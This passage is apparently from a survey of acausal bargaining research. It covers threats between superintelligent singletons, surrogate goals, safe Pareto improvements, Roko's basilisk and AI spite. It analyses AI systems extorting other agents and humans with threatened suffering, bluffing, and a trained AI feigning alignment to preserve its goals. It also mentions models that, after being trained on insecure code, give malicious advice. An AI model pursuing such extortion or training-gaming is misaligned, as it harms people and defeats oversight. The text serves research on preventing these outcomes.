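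The proposal would be safe if all capable agents reached the same conclusions about bargaining, but DiGiovanni sees little reason to expect that. Agents who accept the same decision theory may still model a problem differently or notice different evidence. The best way to bargain also depends on which opponents an agent expects, and agents from different places may expect different ones. DiGiovanni does think that capable agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, partly because fair demands are less risky than greedy ones, but objects to how confidently people infer this from decision theory.

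In the comments on Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Yudkowsky argued that a rational agent should never have to avoid information, since an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes and still respond as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but answered that the past selves of different agents may have wanted incompatible things. Soto also doesn't expect greater intelligence to settle the problem. Getting better at Go makes it easier to beat a human but not a copy of oneself, and cleverer agents will also find cleverer ways to get a bit more than their share.

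*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that an agent can resist acausal influence by not simulating the other agent until it has committed itself. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and retreated to the weaker claim that a small overlap between two sides' commitments need not lead to disaster. In the statue game, committing without simulating the issuer would stop a singleton's own predictions from leading it to concede, but it would not prevent the suffering if the issuer had also committed without simulating the singleton.

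The danger from such issuers depends largely on what they believe about targets in general. They can expect to gain from committing blindly only if they think more than *k*/(*g* + *k*) of their targets will concede. If most capable agents are known or expected to refuse, few issuers will commit blindly unless they would lose almost nothing by carrying out the threat.

### Threats the target never thought of

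A singleton that settles its policy early may also overlook a possibility. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) considers agents that have never thought of some possibility, and so have given it no probability. It uses a version of Chicken in which Alice plays against a predictor that moves first but foresees how she will respond. Alice gets 0 if she drives on and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor drives on, and −10 if they crash.

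A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that Alice will drive on no matter what, so she should drive on. She should swerve if the predictor is "crazy", meaning that it drives on whatever her policy is. If she doesn't know which kind she faces, her expected loss from driving on is ten times the probability that the predictor is crazy. Swerving loses her 1, so she should swerve if that probability is above 1/10.

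Suppose Alice commits herself to driving on before it occurs to her that a predictor might be crazy. She then sees the predictor drive on and realizes that it might be. If she is *closed-minded*, she sticks to her plan, and if the predictor is crazy, they crash. If she is *open-minded*, she asks what probability she should have given to crazy predictors at the start, had she thought of them, and follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. If she decides on one half, she swerves.

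But a normal predictor can foresee that Alice will change her mind if it drives on, so it drives on, and Alice gets −1 instead of 0. She could prevent this by refusing to reconsider whenever reconsidering would let someone exploit her, but then she would crash into the crazy predictors. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always be both best from the starting point and safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer an open-minded agent, even though it can sometimes be exploited.

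A singleton and a distant issuer cannot observe each other, so the singleton can discover new possibilities only through its own thinking. It might adopt a policy of refusing, and only later think of issuers who punish refusal whether or not they benefit. An open-minded singleton would then estimate how common such issuers are. If it decides they are common enough for *eL* to exceed *c*, it will concede, which gives ordinary issuers who foresee this a reason to threaten it. A closed-minded singleton gives ordinary issuers no such reason, but has no defence against those who punish regardless. Surrogate goals are meant to reduce the harm in that case without making the singleton more likely to concede.

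### Norms instead of bargains

Some people expect distant agents to deal with one another mostly through general norms, with individual bargains and threats mattering much less. This view is known as acausal normalcy. Its defenders argue that modelling one particular alien civilization is a lot of work for a single trade, and that an agent does better to work out what a great many civilizations would approve of, since all of them might then reward it. They suggest that respect for boundaries is a likely norm, such as not entering another's territory or tampering with another's mind without consent.

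A norm against extortion could remove the incentive to make threats even if some targets would concede. Suppose agents who uphold the norm withhold help worth *w* from anyone they expect to make threats. The issuer then expects to gain from a threat only if *pg* > (1 − *p*)*k* + *w*. With *g* at 5 and *k* at 1, a *w* of 2 raises the necessary chance of concession from 17% to 50%, and with a *w* of 5 no threat can benefit its issuer.

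Defenders use a result in logic known as Payor's lemma to argue that each agent can uphold a norm on the condition that the others do, without circularity. Let *x* be the statement that everyone upholds the norm, and write □*x* for "*x* is provable". Suppose the agents will uphold the norm if they can prove that □*x* implies *x*, which in symbols is □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. Since *x* implies □*x* → *x*, any proof of *x* yields a proof of □*x* → *x*, and by the supposition *x* is then true. This proves that □*x* implies *x*, so the supposition applies again and gives *x*. The agents never have to simulate one another, which would lead to endless nested simulations.

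The lemma shows that mutual support can begin, but it holds for any *x*, including a norm that lets strong agents extort weak ones. The agents would also have to know enough about one another's reasoning to establish the supposition, which is hard if they have never met.

Critics also question how normal the norms would be. Human ethics reflects human circumstances, and most civilizations could share norms that seem arbitrary to us, such as an aversion to logarithmic spirals. A civilization that respected everyone's boundaries but used most of its resources for acausal dealings would also seem strange to us. Powerful agents may need other agents' approval less, which makes withholding help a weaker sanction against the threateners most able to do harm.

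Even the defenders do not expect AIs to discover and obey such norms automatically. Some critics add that norms that prevent conflict among long-established agents may not protect newcomers who don't know them, such as an AI that has only just taken over its world.

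## Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements as a defence

A policy of refusing threats does not stop issuers that have already committed to carrying them out or that wrongly expect a concession. A *surrogate goal* would make the punishments they inflict harmless to the singleton's original goals. The singleton starts to value something it never cared about before, in the hope that issuers will threaten that instead.

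Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. The first published account, Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, followed in 2017.

### A harmless target

In Baumann's example, Bob threatens to kill Alice unless she gives him money. Alice has foreseen this and changed her values, so that she now cares more about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere 42.82 cm across than about staying alive. Bob therefore threatens to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay, because the sphere would be terrible by her new values. But if she refuses and Bob carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and Alice stays alive.

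A singleton that hates suffering could do the same. In the statue game, a concession raises the issuer's payoff by 5 and lowers the singleton's by 5. Suppose the singleton comes to dislike the sphere exactly as much as the threatened suffering, and that making the sphere lowers the issuer's payoff slightly less than causing the suffering would.

| Threat the issuer carries out | Issuer's loss | Singleton's loss by its new values | Singleton's loss by its original values |
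|---|---|---|---|
| Create suffering | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Make the sphere | 0.9 | 10 | 0 |

If the singleton concedes to either threat half the time, the issuer expects to gain 2 by threatening suffering and 2.05 by threatening to make the sphere, so it threatens to make the sphere. The singleton's expected loss, measured by its original values, falls from 7.5 to 2.5. The remaining 2.5 comes from conceding, and a surrogate goal does not reduce it.

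The singleton has to be as likely to concede to sphere threats as it was to threats of suffering. If it gave in more readily, issuers would make more sphere threats and demand more. If it gave in less readily, they would go back to threatening suffering. When the likelihood is the same, each demand has the same chance of success as before and the issuer loses almost the same amount if it fails, so the issuer has no reason to change its demands. Baumann calls such a change *threatener-neutral*. A change that made threats less profitable could provoke issuers to punish the singleton for making it, and they would target its original goal.

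Neutrality is hard to achieve when issuers differ. Suppose the sphere costs some of them 0.5 and others, who are short of platinum, 1.3. The second group will keep threatening suffering. The singleton could choose a surrogate that costs one of the platinum-poor issuers 0.8 less, but this might also lower another issuer's cost to 0.1, and that issuer would then need only a 2% chance of concession to make a threat worthwhile. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, treats this conflict between neutrality and deflection as a common challenge for surrogate goals. One remedy is to use a rule that picks a different surrogate for each set of circumstances, so that threats against the surrogate are always about as easy to carry out as threats against the original goal.

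The surrogate should also leave Alice's behaviour unchanged when nobody is making threats. Platinum spheres of exactly that size are very rare, so the surrogate would seldom affect her. She could narrow it further, to spheres made to carry out a threat, though she would then need a reliable way to tell threats from trades. Baumann also suggests making the loss grow with the size of the sphere. An issuer who wants a stronger threat can then use a bigger sphere, and has less reason to add a death threat.

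Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an article about keeping AI designs far away from outcomes worse than extinction. He was concerned that an AI might end up maximising the opposite of what its designers value. If the designers had made it hate some worthless object, such as a sphere, above all else, then the reversed AI would fill the universe with spheres instead of torture. Yudkowsky rejected this patch because an AI with such values would not want to keep them. It would have the same reason to protect itself against threats to make spheres as it once had with suffering, so it might add another surrogate or delete the first. Baumann replies that the AI could commit itself to keeping its new values, and that an updateless agent would not need to change them because it would take sphere threats seriously if that were the best policy.

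### Improvements that need no forecast

A surrogate goal is one example of a *safe Pareto improvement* (SPI), a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in April 2026, gives a general definition. Let *s* be a list of the strategies that the agents would otherwise follow, and *S* the set of all such lists under consideration. An SPI is a transformation *f* such that

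*u*ᵢ(*f*(*s*)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*s*) for every agent *i* and every *s* in *S*

where *u*ᵢ is agent *i*'s payoff. The improvement is "safe" because nobody has to know which strategies the agents would have used. Two countries could make exactly the demands they would have made anyway, but agree that if the talks fail they will honour the result of a simulated war.

DiGiovanni points out that an agent can get the benefit of a surrogate goal without changing its values, as long as it responds to threats as if it had. Its policy is *α-concession-equivalent* if, for any demand, it is as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against its original goal that would be α times as bad for the issuer to carry out. In the table above, α is 1/0.9, or about 1.11. An α just above 1 is enough for the issuer to prefer the surrogate. A higher α can compensate an issuer that worries the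 target is only pretending to care about the surrogate. Because failure is slightly less bad for the issuer, it may raise its demands slightly, so the improvement is only approximately safe.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) contains the first formal results. In its model, players send representatives to play a game for them, and cannot or will not put probabilities on how the representatives will play. By default, each player tells its representative to pursue the player's true interests. Suppose instead that the singleton tells its representative to treat spheres as it would have treated suffering. The issuer tells its own representative to threaten only spheres, and to be as reluctant to make one as it would have been to create suffering. The representatives now face the same game with spheres in place of suffering. If they play it as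 they would have played the original, every outcome that would have ended in suffering ends in a sphere.

The guarantee assumes that the representatives play games with the same structure in the same way, and that they ignore any option that is worse than some other option whatever the opponent does. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that, under some further assumptions, finding an SPI is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large game.

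### Token games

Delegation also requires each side to verify what the other's representative wants. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for SPIs that need only promises whose breach an observer could detect afterwards. Their main device is a *token game*, in which the players first commit to take certain actions in the real game depending on what they write, and then write their moves on pieces of paper.

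*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with a version of Chicken in which the players can also pay each other. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never choose this, because swerving always gives them more.

| Moves | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game |
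|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 / −9 | −2 / −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5 / 1 | 5 / 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1 / 5 | 3 / 5 |
| Both swerve | 3 / 3 | 4 / 4 |

If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes in the real game and the first hands over 3 of the 8. Every payoff in the token game is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so the two games have the same structure, and a player who expects to win one should expect to win the other. Two players can therefore agree to play the token game even if each is sure the other will swerve, though they could never agree to toss a coin for who swerves.

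Token games cannot help with the statue game. A token game must rescale each agent's payoffs by multiplying them by a positive factor and adding a constant. Leaving the singleton alone gives payoffs of 0 and 0, and a concession gives 5 and −5. Neither outcome can get better for one side without getting worse for the other, so a safe Pareto improvement must leave both unchanged. A rescaling that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves all of them unchanged, including those for the carried-out threat. The result is the same, by the theorems in the 2026 paper, if the agents can also destroy some of their own wealth or, with these numbers, pay each other. Surrogate goals avoid the problem because only the payoffs that the representatives *pursue* have to match the old game. The real payoffs can improve when the threat is carried out and stay the same otherwise.

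The prospects are better for other games. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine options per player, and found SPIs substantially more often when players could burn money or make payments. They also propose selling a security to an outsider, who collects whenever the players reach a bad outcome. If there is a willing buyer, this gives an SPI in almost every game that isn't purely competitive, but it requires someone who can deal with both sides.

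### Renegotiation

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) drops the assumption that players don't assign probabilities. Its players submit computer programs that can read each other's code. A *renegotiation program* follows a default strategy unless the other program also renegotiates. If both do, and their defaults would lead to a wasteful outcome, each program proposes an outcome that is better for both players, and they switch to it if the proposals match.

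In one example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, no meeting happens and both principals get 0. With renegotiation, the assistants could fall back on the third slot.

The programs might propose different fallbacks, so DiGiovanni and colleagues let each one name a set of outcomes it would accept, which can depend on the other program. They prove that, under certain assumptions, each player has nothing to lose by accepting enough outcomes to guarantee everyone a minimum payoff. A player's minimum is its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome, which is 1 for each principal in the scheduling example. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, describe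 it as each player's least preferred trade. In the statue game it would be −5 for the singleton and 0 for the issuer. A singleton that refused, and would otherwise have received a punishment of 10, would lose no more than if it had conceded, and the issuer would lose nothing.

Players with partly opposed interests can still fail to agree on anything better than this guaranteed minimum, even if they renegotiate repeatedly. The guarantee also holds only if each player believes that others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni now thinks the algorithm needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, so an opponent has little to lose by bargaining harder.

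### Why an agent might decline

An SPI makes everyone better off than under the strategies it starts from, but agents may choose different strategies once they expect an SPI to make the consequences less severe. In the statue game with renegotiation, the issuer loses nothing if a threat fails, so any chance of concession makes a threat worthwhile. Issuers that would have needed a 17% chance of concession without renegotiation could all start making threats.

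Vojta Kovarik made this objection in 2021 with a story about a merchant and some bandits. The bandits ambush the merchant's caravan with real weapons, the caravan gives in, and each side gets a payoff of 3. If the bandits came unarmed and the caravan treated them as if they were armed, each side would get 4, because less would be wasted. But a merchant who knows the bandits will be unarmed can tell the caravan to resist, which gives the merchant 9 and the bandits −1. Bandits who foresee this will keep their weapons. The same problem can arise without the merchant planning it, because if merchants keep hiring whichever guards bring back the most goods, tougher guards will become more common.

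One reply is to let someone who really cares about the substitute make the decision. The merchant and the bandits could each hire a lawyer, and pay each lawyer according to how well their client would have done if the weapons had been real. An agent that rewrites its own values goes further, since all its later decisions will come from the new values. A singleton that answers to nobody could do this more easily than a merchant who has to instruct guards. Kovarik concluded that SPIs would work in some settings and fail in others, and suspected that people already use something like them, for instance when they settle a quarrel with fists instead of knives.

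DiGiovanni describes two conditions an agent might insist on before joining an SPI. *Participation independence* means that the other side demands what it would have demanded if the agent had not joined. *Foreknowledge independence* means that the other side demands what it would have demanded if it had *known in advance* that the agent would not join. A bargainer who asks for 60% of a pie whether or not its opponent joins satisfies participation independence. If it would have asked for only 50% had it known in advance that the opponent would not join, it violates foreknowledge independence. The merchant's order to resist also violates foreknowledge independence, because it depends on expecting unarmed bandits. Some researchers consider this condition important, but DiGiovanni admits that the exact argument for it is less clear.

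Even when demands stay the same, agents may want different SPIs. One surrogate might be slightly better for the issuer and another for the singleton, and if each holds out for its favourite, the original dispute remains unresolved. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments tends to make this choice harder, since every gain can then go to either side. But the stakes may be lower than in the original dispute if even the less favoured SPI removes the worst outcome. A 2026 post that the Center on Long-Term Risk lists among its research adds that an agent might refuse an SPI to signal aggressiveness.

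Oesterheld has also pointed to a "justification gap" in the theory. Even if an SPI improves on the default, it doesn't follow that an agent should choose it, because the agent might prefer a third option. For example, a singleton could prefer a surrogate goal to its present values, then notice that a successor that never concedes might serve it better than either. The issuer might reason similarly, and if both act on that reasoning, the suffering goes ahead. DiGiovanni suggests closing the gap with a transformation that improves on *every* strategy the agents might have chosen, which is the aim of renegotiation. One of Oesterheld's own suggestions is to split the decision in two, so that the agent adopts the surrogate first and considers other commitments only afterwards.

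### When the issuer can only model its target

In a discussion of Kovarik's objections, one AI safety researcher recalled seeing surrogate goals proposed for a single dominant AI that has to coordinate with civilizations elsewhere in the multiverse. But the formal results assume agents that can read each other's code, inspect each other's representatives or at least watch what the other does. We can mostly only infer how well those results apply to agents that never meet.

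Such agents would have much to gain, because a distant issuer has to act on a prediction, which may be wrong. If the prediction is right 95% of the time in the statue game, a singleton that concedes still loses 0.5 on average to mistaken punishments, and one that refuses loses 9.5. If the issuer threatened a surrogate goal instead, both losses would be zero when measured by the singleton's original values.

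But the issuer has to know about the surrogate, because, as Baumann stresses, what it threatens depends on what it *believes* the target cares about. Baumann hopes that advanced AIs could run faithful simulations of each other, and an issuer able to simulate this particular singleton would presumably find the sphere among its values. An issuer with only a general theory of singletons could not deduce a diameter of 42.82 cm. It might work out that singletons tend to adopt surrogates, but it would not know which ones.

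The example above shows roughly how sure the issuer would have to be that the singleton has the surrogate. Call this probability *r*. If the singleton does not have the surrogate, a threat to make the sphere achieves nothing. If it does, the threat has a 50% chance of winning a concession, and threatening the sphere is better for the issuer than threatening suffering only if *r* is above 98%. The singleton could pick a surrogate that takes fewer resources to threaten, but even if making the sphere took none, *r* would have to be above 80%, and every issuer with any chance of a concession would gain by making a threat. A singleton that concedes only 20% of the time is in a better position, since *r* would then only have to be above 20% for a sphere that takes no resources to make. But such a surrogate would still attract issuers that would not otherwise have threatened the singleton.

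If the issuer never learns of the surrogate goal, it threatens suffering as before, and the singleton is no worse off than without the surrogate. A partly informed issuer might threaten both goals, which would leave the singleton's original values just as exposed.

A threat aimed at many singletons at once is harder to deflect. If a thousand singletons each had a different surrogate, the issuer would have to make a thousand different objects to get the effect of creating suffering once. Baumann illustrates this problem with a family whose members all want Alice to live but choose unrelated surrogates. They would do better to share one, but agents that cannot communicate would need a Schelling point to find it. The shared surrogate would have to be obvious to many kinds of minds, worthless to all of them, and about as hard to create as suffering, and nobody seems to have proposed one.

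Distance also turns the advantage of token games into a disadvantage. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prefer promises that others can check afterwards because it is usually easier to observe what people do than to see into their minds. A distant issuer can model the singleton's mind more easily than it can observe its actions, so the only commitments that could influence the issuer are those it can find in its model.

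DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players commit independently. Agents that never meet do so in the sense that neither can see the other's commitment before making its own, but the proof also requires each player to keep its beliefs about the other's program fixed while comparing its own possible programs. A CDT agent would do that, but it would also ignore acausal threats. An agent that takes such threats seriously has different beliefs about the issuer's program depending on which program it considers for itself.

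The proof fails under this correlation, but its conclusion may still hold. A singleton has an additional reason to be willing to renegotiate if its willingness is evidence that issuers are willing too, but a reason to be unwilling if its willingness is evidence that issuers expect renegotiation and are making more threats as a result. Participation independence is also no longer automatic, since an issuer that predicts the singleton will take part can set its demands accordingly. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work in which the core of the argument does not seem to depend on independent commitments, but says this still needs to be checked more precisely.

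DiGiovanni thinks surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitment. An agent that already minds the sphere will be as cautious about provoking threats to create it as it was about provoking threats of suffering. If it settles its demands first, knowing that any punishment will target the surrogate goal, it has no reason to be cautious. Designers could avoid this by giving an AI its surrogate goal from the start, before it has thought about distant agents.

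The designers have no such control over the issuer. In a commitment race, the issuer gains by committing while it knows very little about its targets. But a surrogate goal can deflect the threat only if the issuer learns what its targets value before it chooses a punishment. An issuer that has already committed to creating suffering unless it gets its statues will ignore the sphere. It can still discover the surrogate later and make the sphere instead if it has committed only to doing whatever a target that refuses would mind most.

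## A dominant AI that makes the threats

An AI that arises on Earth and takes control of its region could also make threats itself. Suppose this singleton is now the agent that wants statues in as many galaxies as possible, and an AI far beyond its reach hates suffering wherever it occurs. The singleton could resolve to create billions of suffering minds unless the other AI builds statues. It could also offer a trade, preventing suffering in its region in return for statues elsewhere. The singleton could base threats or trades on anything in its region that distant agents care about, including minds that don't exist yet. As with ECL, it has a reason to do so only if it cares about distant places.

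A government that tortured prisoners to put pressure on foreigners would have to consider its own citizens' reaction, sanctions and perhaps an invasion. In the statue game, the issuer needs only a 17% chance of concession for the threat to be worth making, because it loses just 1 by carrying it out. If a nearby rival would retaliate for the torture and make the issuer lose another 20, the issuer would need an 81% chance. A singleton has no such rival, and nobody within its reach could rescue the victims.

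In a comment quoted on the Alignment Forum's page *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky argues that sane agents should oppose anyone who threatens to bring about the reverse of what others value. He tentatively suggests destroying such agents, but without doing to them what they threatened to do. Distant agents cannot destroy a singleton because they cannot reach it, so they can only refuse to deal with it or withhold help.

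### Why believe the singleton?

The singleton would most like to be believed without having to carry out the threat, because creating billions of minds after the target refuses would not get it any statues. In 2014, Yudkowsky compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player does best by defecting while the other player cooperates because they expect him to cooperate too.

An ordinary victim can look into a blackmailer's reputation or refuse a small demand to see what happens, but a target that cannot observe the singleton has only its model of how the singleton makes decisions. If that model is too crude for the target to tell a singleton that follows through from one that bluffs, the singleton might as well bluff.

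A better model changes the singleton's incentives. Let *d* be the probability that the target recognises a bluff, in which case it refuses. If the target never mistakes a genuine threat for a bluff, and otherwise concedes with probability *p*, a singleton that follows through can expect *pg* − (1 − *p*)*k*, while a bluffer can expect (1 − *d*)*pg*. Following through is better if

*dpg* > (1 − *p*)*k*

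With *g* at 5 and *k* at 1, *d* has to be above 20% if the target would concede to half of genuine threats, and above 80% if it would concede to only a fifth. The singleton therefore has more reason to follow through when the target is good at spotting bluffs and likely to give in to real threats.

It is unclear how a distant target could learn enough to spot a bluff. Simulating a mature singleton would be very difficult. In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), Critch prefers proofs about behaviour to simulations, but these may be no more practical. A reviewer of that post objects that searching for such proofs is intractable and that nobody knows how to extend the results far beyond simple programs playing a prisoner's dilemma.

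### Roko's basilisk

The best-known example of a threatening singleton is an AI that threatens people who lived before it. In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko described an AI that pursues humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if their moral views had developed further. Such an AI would want people to have created it as early as possible. It could not send a message into the past, but people might predict what it would do. Roko argued that it might have committed itself to punishing everyone who knew about the risks to humanity's survival and did not give all their disposable income to reducing them, so that people who foresaw this would give more.

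The AI would particularly target people who had thought about the argument, because they could model the AI best. Merely hearing the argument was supposed to put people in danger, so it was named after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance. Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind, and he wasn't trying to raise money.

A simplified version has two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice lives first and has read the source code of Bob, a program that will run later. Bob will do things Alice likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she doesn't. Alice could follow CDT and still pay, because failing to pay would cause Bob to do things she dislikes. But Bob cannot follow CDT, because nothing he does can change whether Alice left the money. He would need to follow something like a logical decision theory to have a reason to punish her.

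Many commenters gave the CDT reply: once the AI exists, punishing people for their past decisions would only waste resources. Yudkowsky accepted that this might not be enough, because the theories that recommend cooperating with a copy reject the same reasoning. But he thought that no one on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed in this way even if they tried. Unlike Alice, who has read Bob's code, nobody has read the code of a future superintelligence. People with only a vague idea of the AI would expect the same thing whether or not it went on to punish anyone, so their *d* is practically zero and the AI doesn't need to punish them.

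Yudkowsky's other reply was that people should ignore all acausal blackmail, which makes it pointless, but accept acausal trades that benefit both sides. He and Soares later recommended the same policy of refusal against blackmailers in general. Yudkowsky also suggested that a friendly AI could later cancel out whatever the blackmailers had gained, leaving them no motive even if some people gave in. No one has proved that such a policy of refusal is stable.

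Agents that follow CDT may fail to adopt the policy. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes "retro-blackmail", in which the blackmailer predicts the victim from its original source code. A victim that follows CDT might consider binding itself to refuse, but it would reason that doing so now has no effect on what its earlier version chooses, so it would remain open to blackmail.

Different possible AIs would also make opposite demands. If only one AI could ever arise, it would exist whatever people did, so it would have no need to threaten them. If many could arise, helping one would make the others less likely, and each could threaten people who help its competitors. People who take the basilisk more seriously reply that AIs without human values might join forces, because they would all prefer people to build one of them rather than an AI that cares about humans. But such AIs would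 probably differ from one another as much as they differ from us, so it is hard to see why they would agree on what to demand.

The threat could also backfire. One commenter told Roko that the prospect of torture would send a mob with pitchforks to the developers' gates instead of bringing in donations. Roko agreed and said he was on the mob's side.

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the topic from LessWrong for several years. Roko had mentioned that someone at Yudkowsky's institute was having nightmares about the idea. Yudkowsky later said that he had always thought the argument was wrong, but had worried that someone might repair it and saw no benefit in exposing people to it. The ban drew far more attention to the basilisk, and outside writers took it as a sign that LessWrong's users believed the argument, although most users who commented had rejected it.

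A few people find the idea very distressing. In *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023), a LessWrong moderator wrote that about one new user a month arrives with such fears, but that the moderator also knew roughly a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously without worrying about extortion. The moderator advised distressed users to get sleep and exercise, talk to friends and perhaps see a therapist, since further explanation rarely seems to help. According to Futurism's *Dark Beginnings*, Ziz LaSota, the leader of a group whose members allegedly killed several people, was obsessed with the basilisk.

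The moderator's main reassurance is that modelling an AI well enough to make a specific deal with it might take a brain the size of a planet. A commenter agreed that this difficulty probably protects humans, but worried about what happens once there are advanced AIs, which it would not protect.

### Where the suffering would happen

When a threat fails, the suffering happens where the issuer is. If the singleton from Earth is the target, its designers can prepare it to refuse or give it a surrogate goal, but they have no control over the distant issuer. If the singleton issues the threat, the suffering happens in our part of the universe, on whatever scale its resources allow, and its designers might have been able to prevent it. This is one reason why people who work on *s-risks*, risks of suffering on a cosmically significant scale, care whether the singleton makes threats or receives them.

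Even very successful extortion could cause a great deal of suffering. If a singleton made a thousand separate threats in the statue game, 900 targets might concede. The singleton would then gain 4,500 from the concessions and lose only 100 by carrying out the other 100 threats, but it would create the threatened suffering 100 times.

### Spite

The calculations so far assume that the singleton sees only a downside in carrying out a threat. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) considers AIs for which this is false. An agent is spiteful, in the paper's sense, if at least under some conditions it wants to frustrate other agents' preferences as an end in itself. It might want to harm everyone, only members of a certain group, or only those it thinks have wronged it.

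Even a little spite makes threats more attractive in the statue game. Suppose the singleton values each unit the target loses at λ units. It then loses 1 − 10λ by carrying out the threat, because the target loses 10, and gains 5 + 5λ from a concession. At a λ of 0.05, the chance of concession needed to make the threat worthwhile falls from 17% to 9%. At 0.1, the singleton loses nothing by carrying out the threat, so any chance of concession makes the threat worth making. Above 0.1, the singleton would rather create the suffering than leave the target alone.

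Spite also makes threats harder to dismiss as bluffs, because targets who know that the singleton enjoys punishing others will expect it to follow through. An AI that cared about revenge for its own sake might punish people for what they did before it existed, even though it could no longer influence what they did. Human revenge seems to be partly like this. In a review that Macé and colleagues cite, people in economic games take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again. When deciding how severe a punishment should be, they pay more attention to whether it fits the offence than to whether it deters.

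Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training could produce spite. A reputation for spite can be useful in games like Chicken, where opponents give way to someone who doesn't mind a crash, but only if opponents can tell what the agent wants. Training can also reward spite directly. If developers train two AIs side by side and keep whichever scores higher, lowering the other's score by 10 helps an AI as much as raising its own by 10. An AI might also learn spite from people who retaliate even when they gain nothing from it, or it might overgeneralise from what it learned.

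One of their examples of the last kind could be particularly hard to notice. Agents trained together might learn to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. As long as nobody betrays anyone, the punishment never happens, so training doesn't make it less harsh. A singleton could have this kind of disposition without its designers ever seeing it in action.

The proposed remedies address these causes. Developers could judge AIs by how well they do in absolute terms, replace zero-sum games, and remove vengeful behaviour from the examples AIs learn from. They could also reward AIs for helping others and search for situations that provoke spite so they can penalise it. Defining what to penalise would be harder, since an AI sometimes has good reason to punish uncooperative behaviour. Developers would need tests that distinguish deterrence from a wish to do harm.

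Macé and colleagues think such training might help even if an AI ends up with goals its designers did not want, because agents tend to protect their existing preferences. Suppose an AI first learns rough motives that earn it high scores, and these develop into a lasting goal. It might then understand its training well enough to behave as its developers want in order to keep that goal, and later training would do little to change it. Removing spite from the early motives could keep spite out of the goal. However, developers would have to predict which motives training produces and how these turn into a goal, and nobody can do either reliably.

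The early motives may matter much less if training leads to much the same goal whatever happens along the way. Making training less adversarial might still reduce spite in that case, but not if training favours an AI that only pretends to share the goal it is trained for. Macé and colleagues are not confident that anyone can reduce spite in a misaligned AI, but they think the work needs few enough resources to be worth some effort.

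Reducing spite could also backfire, because an AI with human values might get worse deals if others thought it less willing to fight. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because other agents may not know how spiteful the AI is or may have already made their commitments. Both reasons seem stronger when the other agents are too far away to observe the AI. Most of their argument concerns AIs with rivals to fight, but an AI that values harm for its own sake could do harm without a rival or a distant target.

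A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* pointed out that spite in humans goes together with other dark traits, such as sadism and psychopathy, so it might make sense to work on all of them at once. The Center on Long-Term Risk does something similar in one of its two current agendas, which concerns the personas of language models, including malicious ones, and how these arise in training. The Center's list of research includes the finding that training a model to write insecure code can make it give malicious advice and say that AIs should enslave humans.

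That list also includes a partial remedy, *inoculation prompting*, in which developers instruct the model to show an unwanted trait during training, then leave out the instruction when they use the model. The model then shows the trait much less than it would after ordinary training. But later work found that prompts resembling the instruction could still bring the trait out. These experiments show that training can spread or suppress harmful traits in current models, but they are weak evidence about the lasting preferences of an AI that controls a galaxy.

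### Threats as evidence about other agents

A singleton that follows EDT and has no spite may have another reason not to make threats. Oesterheld argues that giving up chances to exploit agents with other values makes it more likely that similar agents elsewhere do the same. By the same reasoning, a singleton that decides to threaten others should expect that more of them have decided to threaten it.

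In the statue game, if targets concede half the time, the issuer of a threat gains 2 on average and the target loses 7.5. Using the earlier notation for ECL, suppose that if the singleton decides to make no threats, the chance that another agent also makes none rises by *s* for agents who share its values and by *d* for agents who don't (*d* no longer refers to spotting bluffs). If both kinds are very numerous and equally common, and each threat is aimed at an agent of the other kind, refraining is better when 7.5*d* exceeds 2*s*, so *d* must be more than about 27% of *s*. DiGiovanni's objection to ECL, that agents correlate mostly with those who share their values, therefore weakens this argument for refraining too. Agents with the same values would have little reason to threaten one another, and the singleton benefits from any statues they extort from others.

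Even if any singleton willing to make acausal threats must already have rejected CDT, it need not take this evidence seriously. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* distinguishes two routes to acausal cooperation, similarity and prediction. Threats can work through prediction alone, since a target may model the singleton well without thinking as it does. The argument against making threats needs similarity, so a singleton could be confident that its targets can predict it and still doubt that its choice is evidence of what they will do.

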